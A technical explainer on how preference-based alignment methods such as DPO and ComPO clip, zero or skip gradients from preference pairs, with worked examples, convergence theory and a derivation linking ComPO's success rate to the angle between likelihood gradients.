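# Gradient clipping and sample exclusion in preference-based alignment of language models

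## Preference pairs, their gradients and what a threshold can do

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on comparisons between responses. It usually comes after pre-training on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A person, or another language model acting as a judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response and the dispreferred response make up a preference pair, and training on many pairs shifts the model towards the kind of response the raters chose.

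Each preference pair affects the model through a gradient, a vector with one entry for every model parameter (the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output). The gradient points in the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, so the training algorithm takes a small step the opposite way. Not every pair gives a gradient worth following, so practitioners set thresholds that shrink some gradients and discard others. They call nearly all of these methods "clipping" or "filtering", although the methods test different quantities and address different problems.

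ComPO (Comparison-based Preference Optimization) uses several such thresholds at once. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method at NeurIPS, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended it. The method's least familiar threshold is a skip rule, which leaves the model unchanged when too few small random changes to its parameters improve its results on a pair.

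### The DPO loss and its gradient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to train a language model on preference pairs, first fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that doesn't need the separate reward model. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes DPO as a standard objective for alignment from a fixed dataset.

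DPO rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and a rater picks $y^+$ over $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $t=0$. Rafailov and colleagues solved the RLHF objective for the best possible model and read the reward off the solution. It equals $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In this expression $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is its probability under the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The prompt term cancels in the difference between two rewards, which leaves the margin

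$$\rho = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right].$$

The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\rho)$. Differentiating it with respect to the parameters $\theta$ gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\rho)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^+|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^-|x)\big].$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, towards the preferred response and away from the dispreferred one. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\rho)$, a single number between 0 and $\beta$, scales the update.

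In the ComPO experiments, Chen and colleagues measured the log-likelihoods of one preference pair under Llama-3-Instruct-8B. Before training on the pair, they were −46.761 for the preferred response and −47.410 for the dispreferred one. The first corresponds to a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²¹, which is normal because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If this model is also the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the margin is zero, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and the weight is 0.05. After one training run with ComPO, the log-likelihoods were −46.728 and −47.520. The preferred response had gained 0.033 and the dispreferred one had lost 0.110, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.143 = 0.0143, the DPO loss is 0.686 and the weight is almost unchanged at 0.0496.

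The weight changes much more when the margin is large. At $\rho = 3$ it is 0.0047, and at $\rho = -3$ it is 0.095, twenty times as much. DPO thus gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders against the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that if the label is wrong and the model is right, the margin is likely to be negative, and DPO makes a strong update in the wrong direction.

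Another limitation of the loss is that it depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-likelihood. If the preferred response's log-likelihood in the example had fallen by 5 and the dispreferred response's by 5.143, the margin, the loss and the weight would have been the same.

In likelihood displacement, the preferred response becomes less probable during training meant to favour it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average. The probability of "Yes" rose by about 0.40 within five steps, but most of the probability later moved to variants of "no".

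### Three faults that a threshold might address

A mislabelled pair records the reverse of the true preference. Cho and colleagues trace unreliable labels to disagreement among annotators, biases of judge models, and surface cues such as length or confident wording. Swapping the two responses reverses the bracket in the DPO gradient, so a mislabelled pair's gradient carries usable information with the wrong sign. Excluding the pair prevents the harm but also discards a comparison that correcting the label would have saved.

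Other pairs have no wrong label to correct, because their two responses are nearly equal in quality. A rater who must choose between two equally good or equally poor answers will still pick one, and DPO will train on that choice as though the preference were firm. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats "distinguishability" (how much better the preferred response is) separately from label errors.

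Two responses can also be alike in likelihood. ComPO calls a pair "noisy" when the two log-likelihoods under the reference model differ by at most 3, but "low-margin" is a more neutral and less confusing name. This margin compares the two responses under the reference model alone, whereas the DPO margin $\rho$ measures change since the reference. A difference of 3 in log-likelihood is a factor of about twenty in probability, so the rule is fairly loose, and the Llama pair above, with a difference of 0.649, falls well inside it. In the 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues state that "noisy" does not presume a wrong label, and they describe the likelihood difference as an imperfect proxy for ambiguity. That caution seems right, because a correct answer and a fluent wrong one can easily have similar likelihoods, and a correctly labelled pair of this kind is very much worth learning from. Razin and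 colleagues link likelihood displacement to a different measure, similarity in the model's internal representations.

The remaining fault is in the gradient estimate, not the pair. DPO computes the gradient of its loss by backpropagation, so a pair's gradient may be misguided, but not because too few samples were taken. ComPO tries $m$ small random changes to the parameters, called perturbations, and builds a direction from the yes-or-no results instead of differentiating a loss. A perturbation succeeds if it raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, and the pair's success rate, $p$, is the share of perturbations that succeed. Chen and colleagues argue that when $p$ is small, the estimate "lacks sufficient information". This can happen even when the pair is correctly labelled and its two responses are clearly different.

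### Four operations under two names

Take a gradient with only two entries, (3, 4), whose length is 5.

Norm clipping scales any gradient longer than a maximum length $c$ down to $c$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $c = 1$, the example becomes (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed the technique to control "exploding" gradients, which can grow so large that a single step wrecks the model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as almost standard in the training of large language models. The cap can apply to each example separately or to the average over a batch, and *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) examines this distinction closely. If one pair's gradient is fifty times as long as another's, capping each at the shorter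 length gives both pairs the same influence, while capping the average preserves the imbalance.

**Zeroing small entries.** ComPO first rescales its estimated gradient to length 1 and then sets to zero every entry smaller than the entry threshold, $\lambda_g$. With a threshold of 0.7, the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), which points in a different direction. In the experiments on Mistral-7B models, the threshold was 0.00022, which kept about 1% of the entries in the output layer, the only layer that ComPO normally updates. The aim is to approximate a sparse gradient, one in which few parameters matter, with little computation.

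ComPO also compares the success rate, $p$, with the skip threshold, $\lambda$. If $p$ does not exceed $\lambda$, the update is (0, 0) and the model does not change. The main experiments used $\lambda = 0.2$, so with the 1,600 perturbations used for Mistral-7B, a pair needed more than 320 favourable results to have any effect. Both ComPO papers list $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda$ as "clipping thresholds", though $\lambda_g$ is applied to the entries of a vector and $\lambda$ to a count of favourable results.

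A pair filtered out before training never produces a gradient. Razin and colleagues, for instance, filtered out pairs whose responses were too similar by their measure. ComPO's likelihood rule resembles such a filter, but it mostly assigns pairs to different training stages instead of removing them. In the standard recipe, DPO trains on the pairs with larger likelihood differences, and ComPO then trains on some of the pairs with smaller differences.

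Removal is a form of exclusion, which means giving a pair zero weight in training. Down-weighting reduces the weight but keeps it positive, as when Houliston and colleagues shrink the gradients of pairs whose preference is uncertain. Skipping an update differs slightly from both, since the pair stays in the dataset and might pass on a later visit, with fresh perturbations and a changed model. But the main offline experiments ran for 100 iterations over the first 100 low-margin pairs, so a skipped pair was apparently never revisited, and skipping amounted to exclusion.

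The shared name for norm clipping and the skip rule is unfortunate, because norm clipping limits gradients that are too large, while the skip rule removes gradients that have too little support, whatever their size. After ComPO rescales every nonzero estimate to length 1, an estimate with 20 favourable results out of 1,600 has the same length as one with 700, so no cap on length could separate them.

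### Two meanings of "few oracle judgements"

A comparison oracle is a procedure that identifies the better of two options but not how much better it is. Each of its answers is an oracle judgement. "Few oracle judgements" can describe two different shortages, and a threshold that helps with one may be useless for the other.

In ComPO, the oracle compares the model before and after a perturbation using each version's likelihoods for the recorded responses, without a person or judge model. The experimenter chooses the number of answers, $m$, but too few of them may be favourable.

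When a person or a judge model compares two responses, its judgement is a vote. Each pair often gets only one vote, which leaves the label uncertain. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) quantifies this uncertainty. If the true rewards differ by 1, a rater under the Bradley–Terry model picks the better response 73% of the time. If reversed and faithful labels are also equally likely beforehand, a test based on a single vote will be wrong 27% of the time about whether the label was reversed, even when it is given the true reward difference.

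ComPO's oracle assumes the recorded label is correct, so more favourable answers from it don't reduce the doubt about that label. ComPO draws its perturbations uniformly from a sphere, so each one is as likely as its opposite. If a small enough perturbation makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, its opposite does the reverse. Reversing a pair's label therefore leaves its expected success rate almost unchanged, so the skip threshold gives almost no protection against mislabelled pairs.

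## Estimating a gradient from yes-or-no comparisons

ComPO is a zeroth-order method, which means it optimises without derivatives. Most such methods estimate the slope in one direction by evaluating a function at two nearby points and dividing the difference in its values by the distance between the points. ComPO gets only a yes-or-no answer, a single bit, for each random direction. One bit reveals almost nothing about a vector with millions of entries, so the method depends on combining a great many answers.

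### The preference comparison oracle

Let $\theta$ be the current parameters and $\theta'$ the parameters after a perturbation. For one preference pair, Chen and colleagues defined the preference comparison oracle in 2025 as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi(\theta,\theta') = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } \pi_{\theta'}(y^+|x) > \pi_\theta(y^+|x) \text{ and } \pi_{\theta'}(y^-|x) < \pi_\theta(y^-|x),\\ +1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

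The favourable answer is −1 because, by the convention of minimisation, −1 stands for a fall in the objective. The answer is +1 in every other case. This includes ties and cases where both responses became more likely, both became less likely, or the preferred one became less likely while the dispreferred one became more likely.

The Llama pair discussed earlier started with log-likelihoods of −46.761 for the preferred response and −47.410 for the other. Suppose that a perturbation moved them to −46.800 and −47.900. The gap would grow from 0.649 to 1.100, so the DPO loss would fall. The oracle would still return +1, rejecting the perturbation, because the preferred response became less likely. DPO allows this kind of change, which produces likelihood displacement. But the basic scheme uses the oracle to test only the individual perturbations, not the combination of them that ComPO takes as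 its actual step.

The 2026 paper extends the definition to a batch $S$ of pairs. Chen and colleagues average the changes in log-likelihood over the batch:

$$\Delta_S^{\pm}(\theta,\theta') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\big[\log\pi_{\theta'}(y^{\pm}|x) - \log\pi_{\theta}(y^{\pm}|x)\big].$$

The batch oracle returns −1 if $\Delta_S^+ > 0$ and $\Delta_S^- < 0$, and +1 otherwise. For a single pair this is the same as the earlier definition, because the logarithm is increasing. For larger batches, the averages can hide pairs that got worse. Suppose the log-likelihoods of two preferred responses change by +0.5 and −0.1, and those of the corresponding dispreferred responses change by −0.3 and +0.1. The averages are +0.2 and −0.1, so the oracle returns the favourable answer, −1, even though the second pair's preferred response became less likely and its dispreferred response more likely.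 Long responses probably count for more in these averages, since a response's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens and the definition doesn't divide by length.

### The basic scheme

One iteration of the basic scheme has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ directions $z_1,\dots,z_m$ uniformly from the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.
2. For each direction, add $r z_i$ to the parameters, where $r$ is a small radius. Compute the likelihoods of the recorded responses and note the oracle's answer, $y_i = \mathcal{C}_\pi(\theta_t, \theta_t + r z_i)$.
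3. Combine the answers into an estimated gradient direction,
$$\hat g = \arg\max_{\|g\|_1\le\sqrt{s},\ \|g\|\le 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\, z_i^\top g.$$
4. Step against the estimate: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\hat g$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

The next iteration starts from the new parameters and uses new directions. For a single pair, each yes-or-no answer requires two evaluations of the perturbed model, one per response, but no backpropagation.

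The sum in step 3 measures how well a candidate direction $g$ fits the answers. A favourable answer contributes $-z_i^\top g$, which is large when $g$ points away from $z_i$. The model then steps against $\hat g$, so it moves towards the perturbations that helped. An unfavourable answer pushes the model away from the corresponding perturbation.

The constraint $\|g\| \le 1$ stops the sum from growing without limit. The other constraint, $\|g\|_1 \le \sqrt{s}$, bounds the sum of absolute entries and favours sparse vectors. A vector of length 1 with $k$ equal nonzero entries has $\|g\|_1 = \sqrt{k}$, so this bound restricts the search to vectors in which only about $s$ entries matter.

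Without the sparsity constraint, the maximisation has a simple solution. Write $u = \sum_i y_i z_i$ for the signed sum of the perturbations. The objective is then $u^\top g$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $\|u\|\,\|g\| \le \|u\|$. Equality holds when $g$ has length 1 and points along $u$, so

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_{i} y_i z_i}{\big\|\sum_{i} y_i z_i\big\|}.$$

When the constraint is in force, the solution shrinks every entry of $u$ toward zero by the same amount, sets any entry smaller than that amount to zero, and rescales the rest. For $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $s = 1.5$, the amount is 0.527, which leaves (0.073, 0.273), or (0.26, 0.97) after rescaling. Chen and colleagues say that solving this problem exactly takes too much computation for a language model, so the practical version of ComPO computes the normalised signed sum and then zeroes its small entries.

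### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the log-likelihood gradient is (1, 0) for the preferred response and (0, 1) for the dispreferred one. The first parameter then affects only the preferred response's likelihood, and the second affects only the dispreferred one's. A good step raises the first parameter and lowers the second.

Suppose that the four perturbations are (±0.6, ±0.8), each of length 1, scaled by a small $r$.

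| Perturbation $z$ | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Answer $y$ | Contribution $yz$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | likelier | less likely | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | likelier | likelier | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | less likely | less likely | +1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | less likely | likelier | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

One answer in four is favourable, so the success rate is 0.25. The contributions sum to (−1.2, 1.6), and dividing this vector by its length, 2, gives the estimate $\hat g = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The update goes in the opposite direction, (0.6, −0.8). With $\eta = 0.1$, the preferred response's log-likelihood rises by 0.06 and the dispreferred one's falls by 0.08.

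DPO would step along (1, −1), the difference of the two likelihood gradients, and ComPO's step is within about 8 degrees of that direction. They are this close because the perturbations (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of which moved both likelihoods in the same direction, cancel exactly. The oracle gave both perturbations +1, the value for a step in the wrong direction, so they would have affected the estimate if they had not cancelled.

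Randomly drawn directions cancel less neatly. If (0.6, 0.8) were drawn four times and the other three directions once each, the signed sum would be (0.6, 4.0). The update would then move the model along (−0.15, −0.99) and make the preferred response less likely, even though all seven answers were correct.

### One-bit compressed sensing

The estimator comes from signal processing. In 2008 Boufounos and Baraniuk posed the problem of one-bit compressed sensing, which is to recover an unknown vector $x$ from measurements that each keep only a sign, $y_i = \text{sign}(a_i^\top x)$, where the measurement vectors $a_i$ are random and known. Each sign shows which side of a random plane through the origin $x$ lies on, and enough planes confine $x$ to a narrow cone. The signs can't determine the length of $x$, because doubling $x$ doesn't change any of them.

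Plan and Vershynin (2012) proposed the maximisation that ComPO uses in step 3 in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*. They proved that it recovers the direction of an approximately $s$-sparse vector with $n$ entries from about $s\log(2n/s)$ measurements, up to a constant that depends on the desired accuracy. The result also holds when some signs are wrong. If each sign is independently correct with probability $p$, the number of measurements in their bound grows in proportion to $(p - \tfrac12)^{-2}$. The bound is therefore 6.25 times as large when signs are right 70% of the time as when they are always right, and 2,500 times as large when they are right 51% of the time. At exactly 50%, the measurements contain no information, so no algorithm can recover the vector.

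The distribution of the random directions also matters. Plan and Vershynin used Gaussian vectors and point out that accurate recovery is provably impossible for some discrete distributions, such as vectors in which each entry is +1 or −1. The four fixed directions in the two-parameter example are therefore fine for illustration but would be a poor choice for a real estimator. ComPO avoids the problem by drawing directions uniformly from a sphere.

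### From signals to gradients

The step from signals to gradients is due to Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*. For a smooth function $f$ and a small radius $r$,

$$f(\theta + r z_i) - f(\theta) \approx r\, z_i^\top \nabla f(\theta).$$

Whether $f$ rises or falls along $z_i$ is therefore very nearly a one-bit measurement of the gradient. The researchers had human feedback in mind. In one of their examples, engineers tune a powered exoskeleton for people with impaired legs. A user may be unable to reliably score a setting for comfort but can usually tell which of two settings is better.

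People make mistakes, so Cai and colleagues allowed the oracle to be wrong at random, as long as it was right with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \delta_0$. Each gradient estimate then needed on the order of $\delta_0^{-2}\, s \log d$ comparisons. ComPO's oracle is deterministic, because the same perturbation of the same model on the same pair always gives the same answer.

The sparsity assumption is meant to reduce the number of comparisons needed in high dimensions. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht showed in 2012 that, in the worst case, any comparison-based method needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to the dimension $d$. For a language model, that would mean hundreds of millions of comparisons or more.

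Even if all the signs are right, the signed sum is a poor estimate of the gradient when there are far fewer perturbations than parameters. Each signed perturbation has an average component of about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$ along the true gradient, and the rest is essentially random. Over $m$ perturbations, the useful components add up to $0.8\,m/\sqrt{d}$, while the random parts grow to a length of about $\sqrt{m}$. When $m$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine of the angle between the signed sum and the gradient is therefore about $0.8\sqrt{m/d}$. Mistral-7B's output layer has about 0.13 billion parameters, so with 1,600 perturbations the cosine is 0.003. The unconstrained estimate is then almost at right angles to the gradient, though a step along it is still slightly downhill. The sparsity constraint can remove most of the random part if the true gradient is sparse.

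Cai and colleagues tested their estimator at a much smaller scale. Their synthetic functions had 500 parameters, of which about 20 mattered at any one point, and they set $m = 20\,s\log(2d/s)$, or roughly 1,565 comparisons per step. In two of the four tests, the oracle gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, but the method still descended smoothly and then stayed near the minimum. If ComPO followed the same rule, 1,600 perturbations of Mistral-7B's output layer would be enough only if no more than four or five entries of the gradient mattered.

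They also trained controllers for simulated robots, where the objective is far from convex and has no obvious sparse structure. For a running robot whose controller had 102 parameters, their method needed about 400,000 bits of feedback to reach the target reward, against roughly 3.2 million for two standard reinforcement learning methods. However, their method needed about four times as many queries. Each comparison gives one bit, while each reward in the standard methods is a 32-bit number, so 3.2 million bits correspond to about 100,000 rewards.

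### The convergence theorem

ComPO's theory requires a function to minimise, and nobody has written one down. Chen and colleagues consider it exceptionally hard to express alignment as a single explicit objective. They assume instead that a suitable objective $f$ exists but remains hidden, and that the preference pairs supply comparisons about it. The theorem in the 2026 paper makes three assumptions about $f$:

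- It is smooth and has a lower bound. Smooth means that the gradient changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance moved, for some constant $\ell$.
- It matches the oracle. For any two settings of the parameters, the oracle returns −1 exactly when $f(\theta') < f(\theta)$.
- Its gradients are approximately sparse, with $\|\nabla f(\theta)\|_1 \le \sqrt{s}\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|$ everywhere.

Let $\Delta$ be an upper bound on how far $f$ can fall from its starting value. Choose a target gradient length $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\Lambda$, both between 0 and 1. The method then runs for $T = 10\,\ell\Delta/\epsilon^2$ iterations, rounded up, and each iteration uses

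$$m = c_m\Big(\log\frac{2T}{\Lambda} + s\log\frac{2d}{s}\Big)$$

perturbations, also rounded up, where the constant $c_m$ must be large enough. The perturbation radius is $r = \epsilon/(40\,\ell\sqrt{d})$, and the step size is $\eta = \sqrt{2\Delta/(\ell T)}$. If every iteration uses fresh perturbations and solves the maximisation exactly, then with probability at least $1 - \Lambda$ the smallest gradient among $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ is shorter than $\epsilon$. The total number of oracle judgements, each computed from the model's likelihoods, is $mT$.

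This total depends only weakly on the number of parameters. For illustration, take $\ell = \Delta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\Lambda = 0.05$, $s = 1{,}000$ and 0.13 billion parameters. The theorem requires 1,000 iterations with about $12{,}500\,c_m$ perturbations each. Doubling the number of parameters would raise the number of perturbations by less than 6%, whereas halving $\epsilon$ would quadruple the number of iterations. Chen and colleagues don't give a value for $c_m$, so the theorem can't be used to set an actual budget.

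The second assumption is by far the strongest. Near any point where its gradient isn't zero, a smooth function decreases along about half of all small perturbations, so the assumption fails even in the two-parameter example, where only a quarter of them succeed. The 2025 theorem made a stronger assumption, that $f$ agrees with the likelihood changes on every pair in the dataset. The 2026 version requires agreement only on one fixed set of pairs, but it also assumes that every iteration uses that set, whereas training in the experiments used new pairs over time.

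The result guarantees only that at least one of the $T$ models has a small gradient, without identifying which one (a best-iterate guarantee). Because $f$ is hidden, nobody can measure its gradient to find that model, and the algorithm returns the last model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a theoretical benchmark. Even a model with a small gradient may not be a good solution, because $f$ need not be convex and its gradient also vanishes at saddle points and poor local minima.

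Cai and colleagues had proved a stronger result under stronger assumptions. For a convex function, their method's final point has a value within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after a number of queries proportional to $s\,\epsilon^{-3/2}\delta_0^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, each step also lowers the function's value until the method reaches that accuracy. Convexity is an unrealistic assumption for a language model, as Chen and colleagues argue, but ComPO loses both guarantees by dropping it.

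### How the proof works

The proof first determines when a comparison has the right sign, meaning the sign of $z_i^\top\nabla f(\theta)$, whether the answer is favourable or unfavourable. For an $\ell$-smooth function, the change in $f$ along a perturbation is $r\,z_i^\top\nabla f(\theta)$ plus a curvature error of at most $\ell r^2/2$. The sign is right whenever the first term is larger in magnitude than the error.

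The 2025 sign lemma applies when the gradient is longer than $\epsilon/2$. With the radius given above, the answer has the right sign if the component of $z_i$ along the gradient is at least $1/(20\sqrt{d})$ in size. A typical component of a random unit vector is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, twenty times as large, so only directions almost at right angles to the gradient fall below this limit. Chen and colleagues showed that fewer than 30% of directions do, so more than 70% of the answers have the right sign. Their bound is loose, since only about 4% of directions fall below the limit when $d$ is large.

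A recovery proposition then turns mostly correct signs into a direction. In the 2025 version, if each sign is right with probability $p$, the estimate $\hat g$ lies within a distance $\tau$ of the true unit gradient with high probability, as long as

$$m \ge c\,\tau^{-4}\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^{-2}\, s\log(2d/s)$$

for some constant $c$. With $p = 0.7$ and $\tau = \tfrac12$, the factor in front of $s\log(2d/s)$ is $400c$. A distance of one half sounds large, but it keeps the estimate within 30 degrees of the true gradient.

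There is a gap between the lemma and this proposition. The proposition assumes that signs flip at random, regardless of the perturbation's direction. But in ComPO the perturbation determines whether the sign is wrong, and all the wrong signs occur when the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Cai and colleagues had also treated curvature errors as random flips.

The 2026 proof closes the gap. Its version of the sign lemma shows that an answer can be wrong only when the perturbation's component along the gradient is at most $1/(40\sqrt{d})$, which happens for at most 5% of draws. The new recovery proposition allows errors that depend on the direction if they occur only in this band. These errors add little bias, because a perturbation almost at right angles to the gradient contributes almost nothing along it, whichever sign it gets. Chen and colleagues bound the bias at one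 fifth of the true signal. The number of perturbations is still of order $s\log(2d/s)$, plus a term for the failure probability.

What remains is a standard descent argument. An estimate within one half of the true direction captures at least half of the possible slope, so each step satisfies

$$f(\theta_t) - f(\theta_{t+1}) \ge \tfrac12\,\eta\,\big(\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\| - \ell\eta\big).$$

Because $f$ can fall by at most $\Delta$ in total, summing the $T$ inequalities bounds the average gradient length by $2\Delta/(\eta T) + \ell\eta$. With the chosen step size this bound equals $\sqrt{8\ell\Delta/T}$, and with the chosen $T$ it is at most about $0.9\,\epsilon$. The recovery proposition must hold at every iteration, so Chen and colleagues allow each one a failure probability of $\Lambda/T$, which produces the term $\log(2T/\Lambda)$ in $m$. If the gradient length is $\epsilon/2$ or less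 at some iteration, the sign lemma does not apply there, but the target has already been met. Otherwise the average is below $\epsilon$, so at least one gradient is shorter than $\epsilon$, though we cannot tell from this argument which one.

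## Why few favourable answers give an unreliable gradient

ComPO's skip threshold of 0.2 rests on the intuition that few favourable answers give a poor gradient estimate. Neither ComPO paper derives this, but the derivation below does not come from them and needs only the oracle's definition and some plane geometry. It partly supports the intuition. The estimate gets worse gradually as the success rate falls, and some of the decline comes from how ComPO combines the answers.

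### The success rate measures an angle

Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of $\log\pi(y^+|x)$ and $\log\pi(y^-|x)$ with respect to the parameters that ComPO perturbs. For a very small radius $r$, the perturbation $rz$ changes the first log-likelihood by about $r\,z^\top g_+$ and the second by about $r\,z^\top g_-$. The oracle's answer is favourable when the first increases and the second decreases, so when $z^\top g_+ > 0$ and $z^\top g_- < 0$.

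Only the part of $z$ that lies in the plane through $g_+$ and $g_-$ affects these products. ComPO draws $z$ uniformly from a sphere, so that part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. The first condition allows the half of the plane centred on $g_+$, and the second allows the half centred on $-g_-$. If the two gradients point the same way, these halves don't overlap and no perturbation succeeds. Each degree of separation between the gradients opens one degree of overlap. If $\varphi$ is the angle between them in degrees, then

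$$p = \frac{\varphi}{360}.$$

The success rate therefore can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the gradients are opposite. It is 0.25 when they are perpendicular, as in the two-parameter example. A rate of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, so apart from sampling error, ComPO skips pairs whose likelihood gradients are within 72 degrees of each other. For these pairs, at least 60% of the small changes that make the preferred response more likely also make the dispreferred one more likely.

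*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) works out the output-layer gradients for two one-token responses when the model assigns equal probability to $M$ tokens. Their inner product is $-\|h\|^2/M$, where $h$ is the model's internal vector at that position, and each gradient has squared length $(M-1)\|h\|^2/M$, so the cosine of the angle between them is $-1/(M-1)$. When $M$ is 2, the gradients are opposite and $p$ is 0.5. When $M$ is 3, the angle is 120 degrees and $p$ is 0.33. As $M$ grows, $p$ approaches 0.25, and ComPO would keep the pair in all of these cases.

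The outcome changes if the model strongly favours a third token. Raising the probability of either response then mostly takes probability from that token, so the two gradients share a large component. When the third token has almost all the probability, the angle between the gradients is 60 degrees and $p$ is 0.17. ComPO would skip this pair, although its two responses are alike only in being unlikely.

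In longer responses, shared text can have the same effect. Suppose the two gradients have equal length, and each is the sum of a common part and a part of its own, with all three parts at right angles to one another. The angle between the gradients is below 72 degrees when the common part accounts for more than 31% of each gradient's squared length. A low count therefore suggests similar gradients, which need not come from similar wording. Razin and colleagues filter by a related but different quantity, a measure of embedding similarity.

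### How far the estimate lies from the ideal direction

The favourable perturbations fill a wedge of the plane, $\varphi$ degrees wide. The middle of the wedge is the direction

$$v \;\propto\; \frac{g_+}{\|g_+\|} - \frac{g_-}{\|g_-\|}.$$

A small step along $v$ raises the preferred response's likelihood and lowers the dispreferred one's. Before ComPO zeroes any entries, its update points along $v$ on average, so $v$ is a reasonable ideal to compare the update with.

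DPO steps along $g_+ - g_-$, which has the same direction as $v$ if the two gradients are equally long. Otherwise the directions differ, because the oracle records only signs, not the gradients' lengths. A small DPO step changes the preferred response's log-likelihood in proportion to $\|g_+\|^2 - g_+^\top g_-$, so the response loses probability (likelihood displacement) when $g_+^\top g_-$ exceeds $\|g_+\|^2$. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* calls this coupling gradient entanglement. When the gradients are 72 degrees apart, the loss occurs only if $g_-$ is more than 3.2 times as long as $g_+$, but at 45 degrees a ratio of 1.4 is enough. A small step along $v$ raises the preferred response's likelihood at any angle above zero. The skip threshold therefore removes the pairs on which $v$ would have the clearest advantage over DPO's direction.

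How close does the update come to $v$? Suppose that ComPO draws $m$ perturbations of $d$ parameters, with $m$ much smaller than $d$.

1. Average $z^\top v$ over all draws, counting each unfavourable one as zero. The result is $\sin(\pi p)/\sqrt{2\pi d}$. The sine comes from averaging the cosine of the angle to $v$ across the wedge.
2. All draws together average to zero, so the unfavourable ones contribute the same amount in the opposite direction. ComPO gives the two groups opposite signs, so their contributions add up to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sin(\pi p)/\sqrt d$ per perturbation.
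3. Over $m$ perturbations, the useful part grows to $m$ times that amount, while the random part grows to a length of about $\sqrt m$.

Dividing the useful part by the total length gives the expected cosine between the update and the ideal direction:

$$\cos(-\hat g, v) \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sin(\pi p)\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}.$$

At $p = \tfrac12$ this is the $0.8\sqrt{m/d}$ of an ordinary one-bit estimate. At lower success rates the factor $\sin(\pi p)$ reduces it further.

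The table gives the values for Mistral-7B, with 1,600 perturbations and 131 million output-layer parameters. An answer counts as correct if it has the sign that $v$ implies, which is −1 for every perturbation with a positive component along $v$. The last column relates to a correction to the estimator that is introduced later.

| Success rate | Angle between gradients | Correct answers | Cosine × 1,000 | Cosine × 1,000, mean subtracted |
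|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18° | 55% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 36° | 60% | 0.86 | 1.44 |
| 0.15 | 54° | 65% | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| 0.20 | 72° | 70% | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 90° | 75% | 1.97 | 2.28 |
| 0.37 | 133° | 87% | 2.56 | 2.65 |
| 0.50 | 180° | 100% | 2.79 | 2.79 |

Chen and colleagues counted the favourable answers for ten low-margin pairs, and the average count ranged from 242 for the eighth pair to 591 for the fifth. If each run used 1,600 perturbations, as in their Mistral settings, the success rates would be 0.15 and 0.37, and the expected cosines about 0.0013 and 0.0026. The estimate for the fifth pair would therefore be about twice as good as the estimate for the eighth.

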